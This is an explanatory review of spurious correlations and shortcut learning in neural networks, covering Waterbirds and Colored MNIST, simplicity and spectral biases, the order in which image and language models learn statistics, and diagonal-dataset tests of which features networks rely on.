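# Which spurious correlations neural networks learn first, and how to predict them

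## What is a spurious correlation, and when does it become a shortcut?

A neural network learns a task from examples. To teach it to recognise animals, for instance, people give it photographs labelled with the right names, and training adjusts the network until its answers match the labels. Several patterns in the photographs would usually produce the right answers, but some of them reflect only how people gathered the photographs. Machine-learning researchers call such a pattern a spurious correlation. Networks learn some patterns earlier than others, and a network may end up depending on a spurious one that fails on photographs from other sources.

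Suppose someone wants a network to tell waterbirds from landbirds and collects 100 photographs of each. In 95 of the waterbird photographs the background is water, in 95 of the landbird photographs it is land, and in the remaining ten the backgrounds are swapped. A rule that ignores the bird and answers "waterbird" whenever the background is water, and "landbird" otherwise, gets 190 of the 200 photographs right, or 95%. The ten it gets wrong are the ones with swapped backgrounds. It will score about 95% again on new photographs gathered in the same way. If half the photographs of each kind of bird had swapped backgrounds, the rule would score 50%, no better than chance.

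The label is the answer attached to each photograph. A feature (called a cue in studies of people) is any property of the input that can help predict the label, so the bird's beak and the colour behind it are both features. The core feature, here the bird itself, is the one the designer intends the network to use, and it still predicts the label when conditions change. The background is a spurious feature because it is associated with the label in these photographs but not in general. The 190 photographs in which background and label agree form the majority groups, and the ten exceptions form the minority groups.

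A shortcut is a spurious feature that a trained network relies on, so the network does well on data similar to its training data and badly where the association does not hold. A spurious correlation in the data does not always become a shortcut. If the spurious feature is harder to learn than the core feature, it tends to do no harm.

### Two datasets that recur in this research

The bird example is a scaled-down version of a real dataset. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, built Waterbirds by cutting birds out of one photograph collection and pasting them onto backgrounds from another. Seabirds and waterfowl, such as pelicans and mallards, count as waterbirds, and all other species count as landbirds. The water backgrounds show oceans and lakes; the land backgrounds show bamboo and broadleaf forest. *ExMap* (2024) lists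 the sizes of the four groups among the 4,795 training images:

| | Water background | Land background |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 1,057 | 56 |
| Landbirds | 184 | 3,498 |

A rule that uses only the background scores 95% on these images too. In the test set, Sagawa and colleagues split each kind of bird equally between the two backgrounds, so that there are enough images of the rare combinations to measure accuracy on them.

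Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, created the other standard example, Colored MNIST, from the MNIST handwritten digits. The task is to tell the digits 0–4 from 5–9. They flipped a quarter of the labels at random, so a model that recognises every digit can score only 75%. Then they coloured each digit red or green. The colour matches the label for 80% of images in one half of the training data, 90% in the other half, and only 10% in the test data. A network trained in the ordinary way scored 87.4% on the training data and 17.1% on the test data. The same kind of network, trained and tested on grey images, scored about 73% on both.

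In Waterbirds, the bird always determines the label, while the background matches it only 95% of the time, so a network that relies on the background has favoured the less reliable feature. In Colored MNIST, colour predicts the label better than the digit does during training, at 85% on average against 75%. A network that relies on colour is therefore doing what its training rewards, and its failure is weak evidence about whether networks favour features that are easy to extract.

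### What "early in training" means

Training by gradient descent adjusts a network's weights, a large set of numbers, in small steps. At each step, the network processes a small batch of examples, and a loss function combines its errors into a single number. The gradient of the loss indicates whether raising or lowering each weight would reduce the loss, and the training program moves all the weights slightly in the direction that does. One pass through the whole training set is an epoch. Standard training lowers the average loss over all examples. The 240 minority images in Waterbirds are only 5% of the training images, so a network can greatly reduce the average loss while getting most of them wrong.

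The number of training steps in an epoch depends on the size of the dataset. Sagawa and colleagues used batches of 128 images, so an epoch of Waterbirds takes about 38 steps and their full run of 300 epochs about 11,000. ImageNet, a common collection of photographs for object recognition, has 1,281,167 training images in its most widely used version, according to the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* by Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues (2023). With the same batch size, one epoch of ImageNet takes about 10,000 steps, nearly as many as the whole Waterbirds run. "After the first epoch" can therefore mean after a few dozen steps or after thousands. The Waterbirds count also leaves out earlier training, because Sagawa and colleagues started from a network already trained on other images, as is usual with that dataset.

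### Competing definitions

In statistics, a correlation is spurious if it is not causal, because it arose by chance or because a third variable drives both of the others. Few machine-learning researchers use the word that way. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, read 287 papers and found a causal definition in 12. The more common reasons for calling a correlation spurious were that it fails to generalise to new data (44% of papers), is irrelevant to the task (36%), does harm (28%) or is not one a person would use (18%). A paper could give more than one reason.

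The statistical sense of "spurious" differs from the working one. Bell and Wang point out that the range of the tides and the brightness of the night correlate only because the moon drives both. Statisticians would call this correlation spurious, but it is stable, and a model could use it to predict tides quite well.

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) classifies decision rules by the data on which they work. Some rules do not even fit the training data. Others fit it but fail on new examples from the same source. A shortcut works on both but fails on data that differ systematically from the training data, where the intended solution still works.

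Their demonstration uses pictures of stars and moons. In training, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons in the other two corners. A simple network classified new pictures with the same layout easily but did no better than chance once the shapes could appear anywhere, because it had learned location. Shape would have worked equally well on the training pictures, as would the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. The Gradient's *Shortcuts*, an essay by three of the same researchers, concludes that there was no reason to expect the network to prefer shape or location. The training data alone give no such reason, but the network did learn location, so something other than the data must explain why. Geirhos and colleagues note that a convolutional network, which applies the same filters at every position, could not have taken this shortcut.

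The definition from Geirhos and colleagues covers any rule that fails, whatever the cause, and an experimenter can apply it by running a test. Its weakness is that the result depends on the choice of test. Bell and Wang observe that no rule holds under every possible change of data, so every correlation fails some test, and researchers rarely say which changes they have in mind. Geirhos and colleagues concede that the intended solution is "in the eye of the beholder". The definition also misses a correlation that holds in all the available data. If every available photograph of a waterbird had water in it, a rule based on the background would pass every test, and the definition would not count it as a shortcut until someone made a picture of a waterbird away from water, such as a gull in a forest.

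*Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (Steinmann, Divo and colleagues, 2024) defines spurious correlations relative to a task. The task's designer states which input features are relevant, and any correlation between an irrelevant feature and the label is spurious, however strong it is. A shortcut occurs when a model bases its decisions on such a correlation. The researchers aim to clarify the overlapping terms "shortcut", "spurious correlation", "confounder" and "Clever Hans behaviour" (named after a horse that seemed to understand human language but was reading its questioners' faces).

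They also separate correlations by origin. Waterbirds spend more time near water, so that correlation comes from the world. If a photographer's signature appeared only on the waterbird pictures, that correlation would come from the sampling. The difference matters in practice because better sampling can remove the correlation with the signature but not the one with water.

On this account, a correlation of 100% can be spurious. Steinmann and colleagues criticise *The Clever Hans Mirage* (Ye and colleagues, 2024) for defining the spurious attribute as "non-predictive" of the label. But what counts as spurious on this account depends entirely on the list of relevant features, which the account takes as given. If the task changes to recognising habitats, the background becomes the core feature and the bird becomes the spurious one. The account also doesn't provide a way to measure how much a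 model relies on a feature.

*Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (Li, Gai and Zhang, 2026) defines a shortcut by comparing two features on pairs of inputs. For example, feature A could be the background and feature B the bird. For all pairs of images that differ in A and agree in B, the score S(A) is the share to which the model gives the same answer, minus the share whose true labels are the same. S(B) is the same score for pairs that differ in B and agree in A. A is a shortcut relative to B if S(A) is smaller than S(B), and the shortcut bias is half the difference, (S(B) − S(A))/2.

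The background-only rule gives different answers for two waterbirds on different backgrounds, though their labels match, so S(A) = 0 − 1 = −1. It gives the same answer for a waterbird and a landbird on the same background, though their labels differ, so S(B) = 1 − 0 = 1. The bias is 1, its maximum. A rule that used only the bird would score 0 on both pairs and have a bias of 0.

This formula gives a degree where Geirhos and colleagues give a yes or no, and it requires the experimenter to name the rival feature. It also counts many features as shortcuts. Li and colleagues intend a shortcut to be both easy to learn and wrong, but the formula measures only the wrong reliance, and the feature doesn't have to predict the label at all. They prove that any model with accuracy above zero and below 100% has some shortcut relative to the core feature. That result is weaker than it sounds, because a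 model's own output, treated as a feature, will usually qualify. Their core feature must also always match the true label, which the digit in the original Colored MNIST does not do if the flipped labels are taken as the truth.

Steinmann and colleagues' definition of a spurious correlation can be applied to a dataset before training, but the other two definitions can only be tested on a trained model. This difference matters to anyone who wants to predict what a network will do.

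### Learned first, represented, relied on

Saying that a network "learned the background" can mean that the background influenced its answers early in training, that its internal activity carries information about the background, or that the background determines its answers after training. Researchers often treat evidence for one of these claims as evidence for another, but each needs its own measurement.

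To find out what a network learns first, researchers track its accuracy on each group during training. Sagawa and colleagues report results at two points in ordinary training on Waterbirds. After one epoch, the network's test accuracy was 93.8% on average (with the groups weighted by their size in training) and 6.7% on the worst group. After 300 epochs, it was 97.3% on average and 60.0% on the worst group.

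A score of 6.7% is far below chance, which suggests that the network was relying on the background. Waterbirds are rare in the training set, and a network that always answered "landbird" would also get every waterbird on land wrong, but its average accuracy would be only 77%. To reach 93.8%, the network must have recognised at least three quarters of the waterbirds on water.

Accuracy on the training images can be misleading. By the end of the long run, the network classified all of them correctly, including the exceptions, but still misclassified 40% of the test images in the worst group. It had fitted the exceptions without learning a rule from them that generalized to the test images.

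A network doesn't always end up relying most on the feature it learns first. On Colored MNIST, Li and colleagues found that their network learned colour quickly at the start, and the digit became dominant only later.

Researchers usually test what a network represents with a probe, a small classifier trained on the network's internal activations. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, used images with a simple digit in the top half and a harder picture, the core feature, in the bottom half. When the top half predicted the label perfectly in training, the network scored 0% on the worst group of mismatched images. Yet a logistic regression on the output of its last convolutional layer could still classify the bottom half with high accuracy, at least where that half showed digits or clothes. Such a probe shows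 that a linear classifier can extract the information, but not that the network uses it. The probe was also trained on balanced data that the network never had.

A conflict test measures reliance by presenting inputs whose features point to different labels and recording which feature the network's answer follows. A waterbird on land is one such input, so the worst-group score at the end of training is a conflict test. In the Colored MNIST test set, colour and digit point to different labels in about 70% of the images. Geirhos and colleagues show a cat with an elephant's skin texture, which standard networks classify as an elephant. *Spawrious* (2023), a benchmark of images with controlled backgrounds, reverses the training correlation at test time. Its rationale is that even people use context, and that relying on context becomes harmful when it can trigger the answer alone.

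Removing the spurious feature is a different test and can give a very different result. On their own version of Waterbirds, Kirichenko and colleagues measured 73.8% accuracy on the worst group with ordinary backgrounds and 93.7% after replacing the backgrounds with plain grey. Together, the two scores show that the network could recognise the birds but the background was overriding that ability. The network may have acquired some of that ability before training on Waterbirds, because it too had been pretrained on ImageNet.

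Results on conflict tests also depend on which exceptions the tests contain. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) changed the mix of species within the minority group of Waterbirds, a standard benchmark, while leaving the backgrounds alone. Most of the existing training methods it compared lost a good deal of worst-group accuracy. For the method that had slightly led on the original test, accuracy dropped by about 34.7%.

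## Do networks fit simple statistics before complex ones?

On Waterbirds, the background was already influencing the network's answers after a few dozen steps, and on Colored MNIST the network learned colour before it learned the digit. Several groups of researchers think such cases follow a general order, in which gradient descent fits whatever is simple first and adds complexity later. Some use "simple" to describe the function a network computes, while others use it to describe the statistics of the data that the network uses, and each sense has its own test.

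### Nearly linear functions

A linear classifier multiplies each pixel value by a fixed weight, adds up the results and picks a class based on whether the total is above a threshold. *SGD on Neural Networks Learns Functions of Increasing Complexity* (Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues, 2019) measured how much of a network's accuracy early in training such a classifier can explain.

Their measure uses mutual information, the number of bits that one variable reveals about another. Let Y be the label, F the network's answer and L the linear classifier's answer. I(F;Y) is what the network's answer reveals about the label, and I(F;Y|L) is what it still reveals to someone who already knows L. The difference

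μ = I(F;Y) − I(F;Y|L)

is the part of the network's success that the linear classifier accounts for. If the network's answer adds nothing to L, the ratio of μ to I(F;Y) is 1.

One of their tasks was to tell the first five classes of CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, from the last five. When the network had just caught up with the best linear classifier, the ratio was 0.80. For a random classifier with the same accuracy as the linear one, it was 0.31, so the network's successes overlapped with the linear classifier's far more than equal accuracy alone would explain. The comparison slightly overstates the overlap, because several linear classifiers do equally well on this task and the researchers picked the one that best matched the network at that step.

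Nakkiran and colleagues warn that the network's decision boundary may be very complicated even when a linear classifier agrees with most of its answers. They also tried using simpler convolutional networks, with two, four and six layers, to explain an 18-layer one. The phases were less distinct for the larger of these simpler models, but the six-layer network still had a ratio of 0.72, compared with 0.40 for a random classifier of equal accuracy.

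### Low frequencies

A function has a high frequency if its value goes up and down many times as the input changes slightly. In *On the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks*, Rahaman, Baratin and colleagues (2018) trained a network to reproduce a sum of ten sine waves from 200 points on an interval. The lowest-frequency wave completed five cycles over the interval and the highest-frequency wave completed 50. The network fitted the low-frequency waves first, even when the highest-frequency wave was ten times as tall as the lowest and missing it added about 100 times as much to the squared error. The network therefore did not start with the wave that would have reduced its loss the most.

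This tendency is called spectral bias, and *Lecture notes on Physics Informed Neural Networks, Neural Operators, and their applications* (2026) still present it as a standard property of fitting functions by gradient descent. *On the Activation Function Dependence of the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks* (2022) generalizes the definition by replacing sine waves with the eigenfunctions of a suitable operator. The corresponding eigenvalues are a leading explanation of the order in which networks learn these functions.

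Rahaman and colleagues also tested the idea on two classes of MNIST digit. They added a wave to the target values that rose and fell as the overall brightness of the image increased. A slow wave damaged the network's performance on new images. With a fast wave, performance on new images improved at first and got worse later, because the network fitted the true labels before it fitted the wave. High frequencies become easier to learn, however, when the inputs lie on a complicated curve or surface within the space of possible inputs.

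The frequency of a function describes how quickly its output changes as its input changes, while the frequency of an image describes how quickly brightness changes from one pixel to the next. A linear classifier whose weights form thin stripes responds to a high-frequency part of the image, but its weighted sum of the pixels changes smoothly as the image changes, so it is as simple a function as any other linear classifier. Evidence that networks learn low-frequency functions first therefore doesn't imply that an image network learns blurry outlines before fine texture.

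Wang, Veldhuis and colleagues, in *What do neural networks learn in image classification?*, a paper for the 2023 ICCV computer-vision conference, tested the order of image frequencies directly. They divided the frequencies of small artificial images into four bands and made four datasets, one for each band. Every dataset had four classes:

| Class | Frequencies in its images |
|---|---|
| C0 | The three other bands, plus a special pattern |
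| C1 | The three other bands |
| C2 | All four bands |
| C3 | Only the chosen band |

The network learned C3 first in all four datasets, even when C3's band was the highest. If networks always learned low frequencies first, it would have learned C3 late in that case. Wang and colleagues conclude that networks learn the most distinctive frequencies first, whether they are low or high.

The experiment rules out a fixed order, by frequency band, in which the network learns classes. It is weaker evidence that the network learned high frequencies first. When C3 contained only the highest band, its images were also the only ones without low frequencies, so the network could have recognised them by that absence.

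The results on photographs are similarly ambiguous. For each class in a ten-class subset of ImageNet, the researchers counted how many other classes had less energy on average at each frequency and subtracted the number that had more. In its first 1,200 steps, the network learned zebras and hummingbirds fastest. Zebras had unusually high energy at middle and high frequencies, meaning more fine detail than the other classes, while hummingbirds had unusually low energy at almost all frequencies, including those that carry fine detail.

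They then looked for frequency shortcuts, small sets of frequencies that are enough for the network to predict a particular class. For each class, they ranked frequencies by how much removing each one raised the loss, then kept only the top 5% in every test image. With only the zebra frequencies left, the network still recognised 80% of zebras but also classified 12% of the other images as zebras. For container ships, the figures were 54% and 19%.

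A further test used drawings, sculptures and other depictions of horses, and counted "zebra" as the right answer because the two animals have similar shapes. The network classified only 3% of them as zebras. The researchers took this as a sign that it had learned the stripes and neglected the shape, but a network that had learned exactly what distinguishes a zebra from a horse would also fail this test.

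### Means and covariances

A third sense of "simple" concerns the statistics of the data. The distributional simplicity bias is the hypothesis that networks use the mean of each class first, then the covariance, then higher-order statistics. For images, the mean is the average image of the class, the covariance measures how each pair of pixel values varies together, and higher-order statistics involve three or more pixel values at a time.

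Refinetti, Ingrosso and Goldt (2022), in *Neural networks trained with SGD learn distributions of increasing complexity*, first analysed a single artificial neuron, which can only draw a straight boundary. Each of the two classes filled a rectangle in a plane, and a straight line could separate them perfectly. Early in training, the neuron's weights pointed along m, the difference between the class means. They then turned towards Σ⁻¹m, where Σ is the covariance within the classes. Multiplying by Σ⁻¹ reduces the weight on directions in which the data are widely spread. Finally, fourth-order statistics pushed the boundary towards the perfect line.

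Deep networks are too complicated for this calculation, so the researchers made copies of CIFAR-10 that preserved only some of its statistics. The crudest copy kept each class's mean and covariance and was otherwise random. The two better copies contained artificial images from generative models. The researchers trained the same network from the same starting weights on each copy and measured its accuracy on real photographs. The network trained on the crudest copy was as accurate as the one trained on real images for about 50 steps, or 6,400 images. The networks trained on the better copies matched it for about 1,000 and 2,000 steps.

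A network already trained on ImageNet went through the same sequence, but faster. This matters for Waterbirds, where networks usually start from ImageNet training. Equal accuracy is indirect evidence, though, because two networks can be equally accurate for different reasons.

Belrose, Pope and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity*, trained networks on real images and tested them throughout training on altered ones. If a network uses only low-order statistics, it should answer "goldfish" when shown a picture of a dog that has been given the low-order statistics of goldfish pictures. It should also be no less accurate on images with all their higher-order statistics removed.

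One method for the first test replaces each pixel value with the value of the same rank at the same position in the other class. If a dog picture is brighter at some position than 70% of dog pictures, the edited picture gets the value that is brighter than 70% of goldfish pictures at that position. A person still sees a dog, with slightly darker grass and reddish fur. A second method also matches the covariances, using the formula T(x) = A(x − m₁) + m₂. Here m₁ is the mean of the original class, m₂ is the mean of the other class, and the matrix A changes the covariance while moving the images as little as possible.

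For the second test, they generated the most random images possible with a given set of statistics. The simplest version draws every pixel value independently from its distribution in the class. Another draws whole images from a Gaussian distribution with the class's means and covariances. The resulting CIFAR-10 images look nothing like animals or vehicles.

Early in training, the networks' classifications followed the images' statistics. For edited images, Belrose and colleagues counted the class that supplied the statistics as the correct answer. With ten classes, accuracy would have been well below 10% if the editing had no effect. Accuracy on the rank-edited images peaked after about 500 steps, and one type of network reached over 40% on images with edited covariances after about 1,000. On the random images, accuracy peaked earlier when the images matched a class only in the statistics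 of individual pixels than when they also matched its covariances. Some networks were briefly more accurate on images of independent random pixels than on real photographs.

By the end of training, after about 65,000 steps, the networks had become much less sensitive to low-order statistics, and their accuracy on the random images was often below chance. The decline was small on MNIST, where means and covariances are enough to generate recognisable digits.

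This seems to contradict Nakkiran and colleagues, who found that the part of a network's success that a linear classifier explains stays level until the end of training, but the two results come from different kinds of test. On ordinary photographs, simple and complex statistics usually point to the same answer, so a network can keep getting the easy images right while changing the features it relies on. The edited images show this change because they are a conflict test, in which the two kinds of statistics point to different answers.

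Many spurious features are visible in the mean, such as the colour in Colored MNIST or a blue background. In one experiment, Refinetti and colleagues grouped birds with ships because pictures of both tend to have blue backgrounds. A network that uses only means can exploit such a background, but a bird's shape barely shows in the means because the bird's position varies from picture to picture.

### From word frequencies to longer contexts

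Language models learn to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, from the tokens before it. The simplest statistics of text are the frequencies of single tokens (unigrams), followed by those of pairs (bigrams) and triples (trigrams). Belrose and colleagues prove that these frequencies are text's equivalent of means, covariances and higher-order statistics, so the hypothesis that networks fit simple statistics first also applies to language models.

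They tested it on Pythia, a family of language models from EleutherAI with copies saved throughout a training run of 143,000 steps. They generated nonsense text with the right unigram or bigram frequencies and measured how well each copy predicted it. The loss reached its minimum on unigram text first and then on bigram text, both between steps 64 and 256, within the first 0.2% of training. Both losses then rose until about step 1,000, as the models began to rely on structure that the nonsense text lacked.

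After that, the losses fell again, at least in the larger models. The researchers attribute this to in-context learning, in which a model uses the earlier part of a text to work out the pattern of the rest. The largest model, with 12 billion parameters, showed some in-context learning on unigram text by step 1,000 and on bigram text after step 8,000. The second fall is therefore not a return to the early statistics. Losses on text with the right three- and four-token sequences did not rise in the same way, though the three-token loss levelled off at about the same time.

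*Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning* (2026) extends this order to much longer contexts. It defines a token's dependency length as the shortest context that gives the model 90% of the predictive performance it has with the full context. On average, models learn tokens steadily later as dependency length increases, up to lengths of more than 256 tokens.

The statistics that models learn early keep some influence later in training. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (2025) found that larger models shift towards the statistics of longer sequences, while smaller models stay closer to those of short sequences. But the models kept giving common words more probability than five-token statistics would predict.

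Simple statistics also remain encoded in trained models. *The Direction of Ignorance* (2026) reports that a single direction in the internal activity encodes word frequency in the trained models it examined, including Pythia, Llama and Qwen. In Pythia, this direction was absent before training and present within a few thousand steps. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) used probes to separate single-token frequency from the information that a pair or triple of tokens adds. In both models tested, single-token frequency was the easiest to read out, and the information added by pairs and triples was much harder.

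The order also helps to forecast when a model will learn a fact. *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable* (2026) scored facts by how strongly unigram, bigram and trigram counts in the training text favour the right answer. In two small Pythia models, the best-fitting formula gave less weight to unigrams and more to longer sequences as training progressed. On new facts, it explained 78–79% of the variation in how the models' preference for the right answer developed. The exact timing was harder to predict, and for two of the three models tested, the forecasts were at best moderately more accurate than guessing the same time for every fact.

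*Developmental approach reveals the statistical learning of Neural Language Models* (2026) trained models on small artificial languages whose words belonged to categories and subcategories. The models first treated all the words in a broad category as interchangeable and only later distinguished the subcategories, even when the categories were rearranged within the sentence. Language models therefore don't necessarily learn words first and then assemble them into grammar. The result may not carry over to English, but it shows that a pattern can be simple because it is coarse as well as because it is short.

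### Where the senses of "simple" disagree

The single neuron that Refinetti and colleagues studied computed a linear function throughout training, but the statistics that shaped this function became more complex. Measuring only the function's complexity would have missed this change.

The two senses of "simple" can predict opposite learning orders. A straight line separates the rectangles perfectly, but it depends on fourth-order statistics. By contrast, if two pixels are always equally bright in one class and always differ in the other, covariances reveal the difference, but no linear classifier can separate the classes. A network that learns linear functions first should learn the rectangles before the pixel pair, while one that learns low-order statistics first should do the reverse. Neither group of researchers compared two such features directly.

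Description length gives another ranking. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2023), in *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?*, gave networks random weights and recorded the functions they computed on seven binary inputs. Functions with short descriptions appeared far more often than others. This is a bias in what networks compute before training, and it does not by itself imply an order of learning. Ranking by description length also conflicts with the other two measures on the rule "answer yes if the number of ones is odd". The rule is very short, so by description length it should be learned early. By frequency it should be learned last, because changing any one input changes the answer, which makes it the highest-frequency function possible. It should also be last when ranked by how many inputs a statistic must include, because no statistic that leaves out even one of the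 seven helps to predict it.

In text, a low-order statistic can span a long context. The theorem of Belrose and colleagues counts two words that tend to occur 200 tokens apart as a second-order statistic, just like two neighbouring words, although their experiments left out pairs with gaps. If networks learn shorter dependencies first, however, they should learn to predict a word much later when only such a distant partner can predict it.

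Suppose a photographer's signature is spuriously correlated with the waterbird class. If it always appears in the same corner of the waterbird pictures, it changes the class mean there, and a linear classifier can detect it. By both senses of simplicity, the network should learn it early, even though its thin strokes are a high-frequency part of the image. If the signature appears in a different place each time, it hardly changes the mean at any one pixel, and a linear classifier can barely use it. By both senses, the network should then learn it late, even though the rule "waterbird if there is a signature" is just as short as before.

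## When several features predict the label equally well, which does a network choose?

The features in Waterbirds and Colored MNIST differ in how reliably they predict the label, so neither dataset can show which feature a network relies on when all are equally predictive. Researchers therefore build training sets in which each of several features predicts the label perfectly, then use a conflict test to see which one the network relies on.

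### The diagonal training set

In *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?* (2021), Scimeca, Oh and colleagues turned this idea into a general procedure. Suppose images can show any of three shapes in any of three colours, which makes nine combinations. The training set contains only three: red ellipses labelled 1, green squares labelled 2 and blue triangles labelled 3. The researchers call this a diagonal dataset because these combinations lie on the diagonal of a grid with a row for each colour and a column for each shape. Colour alone always gives the right label, and so does shape.

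The test images cover all nine combinations equally. Faced with a blue ellipse, a network that relies on colour answers 3 and a network that relies on shape answers 1. The researchers give the network a separate score for each feature, called its unbiased accuracy, which is the share of test images on which the answer matches that feature. With K features that each take L values, the score of network f for feature k is

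acc_k(f) = (1/L^K) Σ Pr[f(X(i₁, …, i_K)) = i_k]

Here X(i₁, …, i_K) is a random image whose first feature has the value i₁, whose second has the value i₂, and so on. The sum runs over all L^K combinations.

A network that relies entirely on colour scores 100% for colour and 1/L for shape, because each colour appears equally often with every shape. In the grid of nine, its answer matches the shape only in the three diagonal cells, so its score for shape is 3/9 = 1/3. No network can therefore score 100% for two features, and a network that ignores a feature scores 1/L for it.

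Scimeca and colleagues applied the test to dSprites, a collection of simple shapes on a black background, after adding colours. In the training set, colour, scale, shape and orientation each had three values, and each alone determined the label, while position varied at random. They trained three networks ten times each, from different random weights: a fully connected network, a 20-layer convolutional network (ResNet20) and a vision transformer, which divides an image into patches and uses attention to combine information from them.

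The score for colour was close to 100% in all three architectures. In the fully connected network and the transformer, the other three features scored about 33.3%, so these networks made almost no use of them. ResNet20 made some use of scale, less of shape and least of orientation. When colour no longer predicted the label, the networks relied most on scale, and the remaining features kept their order.

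The researchers repeated the test on UTKFace, a collection of face photographs labelled by age, gender and ethnicity, using two values for each feature. No single feature dominated, but all three architectures relied most on ethnicity, then gender, then age. If ethnicity and age predicted a label equally well, a network would tend to use ethnicity unless its designers intervened.

None of the three scores was high enough to explain why the networks classified all the diagonal faces correctly. The researchers suspect that the networks also used an unlabelled feature. The networks may have done so, but a network that took a majority vote among age, gender and ethnicity would also classify every diagonal face correctly, while scoring only 75% for each feature.

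### What an untrained network already makes easy to read

A year earlier, in *What shapes feature representations?*, Hermann and Lampinen (2020) trained networks on images that each had one of ten shapes, ten textures and ten colours. In some training sets, two of these three features each determined the label perfectly and the third was irrelevant. The researchers then used linear probes, on images where the features were uncorrelated, to measure how easily each feature could be read from the network's internal activity.

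In both architectures tested, AlexNet and ResNet-50, colour was easier to read than shape when both predicted the label, and shape was easier to read than texture when those two did. Training sometimes made the less readable feature harder to read than it had been in the untrained network, even though that feature predicted the label perfectly. This happened to shape in two of AlexNet's layers when colour and shape both predicted the label.

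The untrained networks, with random weights, showed the same order. A probe could read colour perfectly from the last convolutional layer of an untrained AlexNet, and could read shape better than texture. Hermann and Lampinen suggest that a network usually comes to rely on the feature that is easiest to read from it before training. Predicting that feature requires training only the probes. The order is not the same for all images, though. These networks favoured shape over texture, while the ImageNet networks of Geirhos and colleagues classified a cat with elephant skin by its skin rather than its outline.

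These results concern what the networks represent. In a separate experiment with strings of ones and zeros, Hermann and Lampinen also measured how much the networks relied on each feature. They could read the harder feature from a network reliably only when the network was using it, but they could read the easier feature fairly well even when it was useless for the task. Being unable to read a hard feature is therefore better evidence that a network ignores it than being able to read an easy feature is that the network uses it.

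*Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (Lampinen, Chan and Hermann, 2024) showed that a network can represent two features very unequally even when it uses both equally well. A network was trained to report an easy feature, the value of a single input, and a hard one, whether the sum of four other inputs was odd, through separate outputs. It learned both perfectly, but the easy feature accounted for much more of the variation in its internal activity. Teaching the hard feature first narrowed the gap without closing it. Some combinations of architecture, optimiser and task weakened or even reversed such biases.

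### Ignoring a feature completely

In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) defined the simplicity of features before training any networks, and directly measured how much the networks relied on each feature. They count a feature as simpler if a decision boundary using that feature alone needs fewer straight pieces to classify as well as possible.

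In one dataset, each input was a list of 50 numbers. The first number was positive for one class and negative for the other, so one threshold separated the classes. For each of the other 49 numbers, the classes alternated across five bands of values, so separating them took four thresholds. The researchers also rotated the data at random so that no feature lined up with a single coordinate of the input.

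They trained fully connected, convolutional and recurrent networks. To test reliance on a feature, they scrambled it by replacing its values with those from randomly chosen examples, which removed any connection with the label. They then measured how well the network's outputs ranked one class above the other, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. Scrambling the simple feature reduced this score to 0.5. Scrambling all the complex features left it at 1.0 and hardly changed the outputs. Fully connected networks relied on the simple feature alone even with 249 complex features.

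Without the simple feature, networks trained on the same number of examples learned the complex ones and reached 100% accuracy. The preference for the simplest feature also held when no single threshold on any feature could separate the classes. When one feature had five bands and the rest had seven, the networks relied entirely on the one with five.

The researchers obtained the same result with images. They placed a handwritten 0 above a photograph of a car for one class, and a handwritten 1 above a photograph of a truck for the other. Four convolutional architectures classified new pairs perfectly, and scrambling the photographs did not change their answers. When trained on the photographs alone, one of the four, GoogLeNet, reached 95.4% accuracy, so the digits were slightly more useful in practice, although both halves determined the label. A network that ignores the photographs may still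 represent them, as Kirichenko and colleagues found with a probe on similar two-part images.

Shah and colleagues also proved a version of the result for a network with one hidden layer. In their setup, one input separates the classes with a single threshold, a second separates them with three bands, and the rest are noise. The network is almost perfectly accurate after a number of training steps that does not grow with d, the number of inputs. At that point, its weights on the single-threshold input are roughly √d times as large as those on the three-band input, which have barely moved from their starting values.

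*Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (Morwani, Batra and colleagues, 2023) extended the proof to many more kinds of data and to the end of training. The result covers infinitely wide networks with one hidden layer, trained on data in which exactly one input can separate the classes with a single threshold. If training converges under the paper's conditions, the final network depends on that input alone, no matter how many other inputs would also be sufficient. The inputs must be independent of each other within each class. The gap between the classes on the simple input must also be at least twice the distance between some opposite-class values on every other input, so the simple input has a wider gap as well as a simpler boundary.

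Their results on real data are less specific. Networks trained on Waterbirds depended on only a few directions in input space, although a second network could classify well using the remaining directions. This is evidence that the networks relied on only some of the useful directions, but it does not establish that those were the simplest.

### Solution volume and Kolmogorov complexity

Scimeca and colleagues count solutions to explain why a network would rely on colour when shape works just as well. Every possible setting of a network's weights is a point in a space with one dimension per weight, and a solution is a point that fits the diagonal training set almost perfectly. Some solutions rely entirely on colour, and others entirely on shape. If the colour solutions fill much more of the space, training from random weights is more likely to end at one of them.

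To compare these regions, the researchers needed networks that relied on the less popular features. They trained these networks on all combinations of features, with labels that followed only the chosen feature. They then looked at how the loss on the diagonal images changed around each solution. The loss stayed low over a wide area around a colour solution (a "flat minimum") but rose steeply around an orientation solution.

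They also measured each solution's basin of attraction, the region from which training leads back to the same kind of solution. They shifted the weights by a random amount, trained again on the diagonal images for 50 epochs, and recorded how large a shift was needed to change the feature the network relied on. Networks that began near a colour solution returned to colour even after large shifts, while those that began near the other solutions moved towards colour as the shifts grew.

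A third comparison used a path between a colour solution and an orientation solution along which the loss on the diagonal images stayed near zero. Networks on most of the path relied on colour, and only those near the orientation end relied on orientation.

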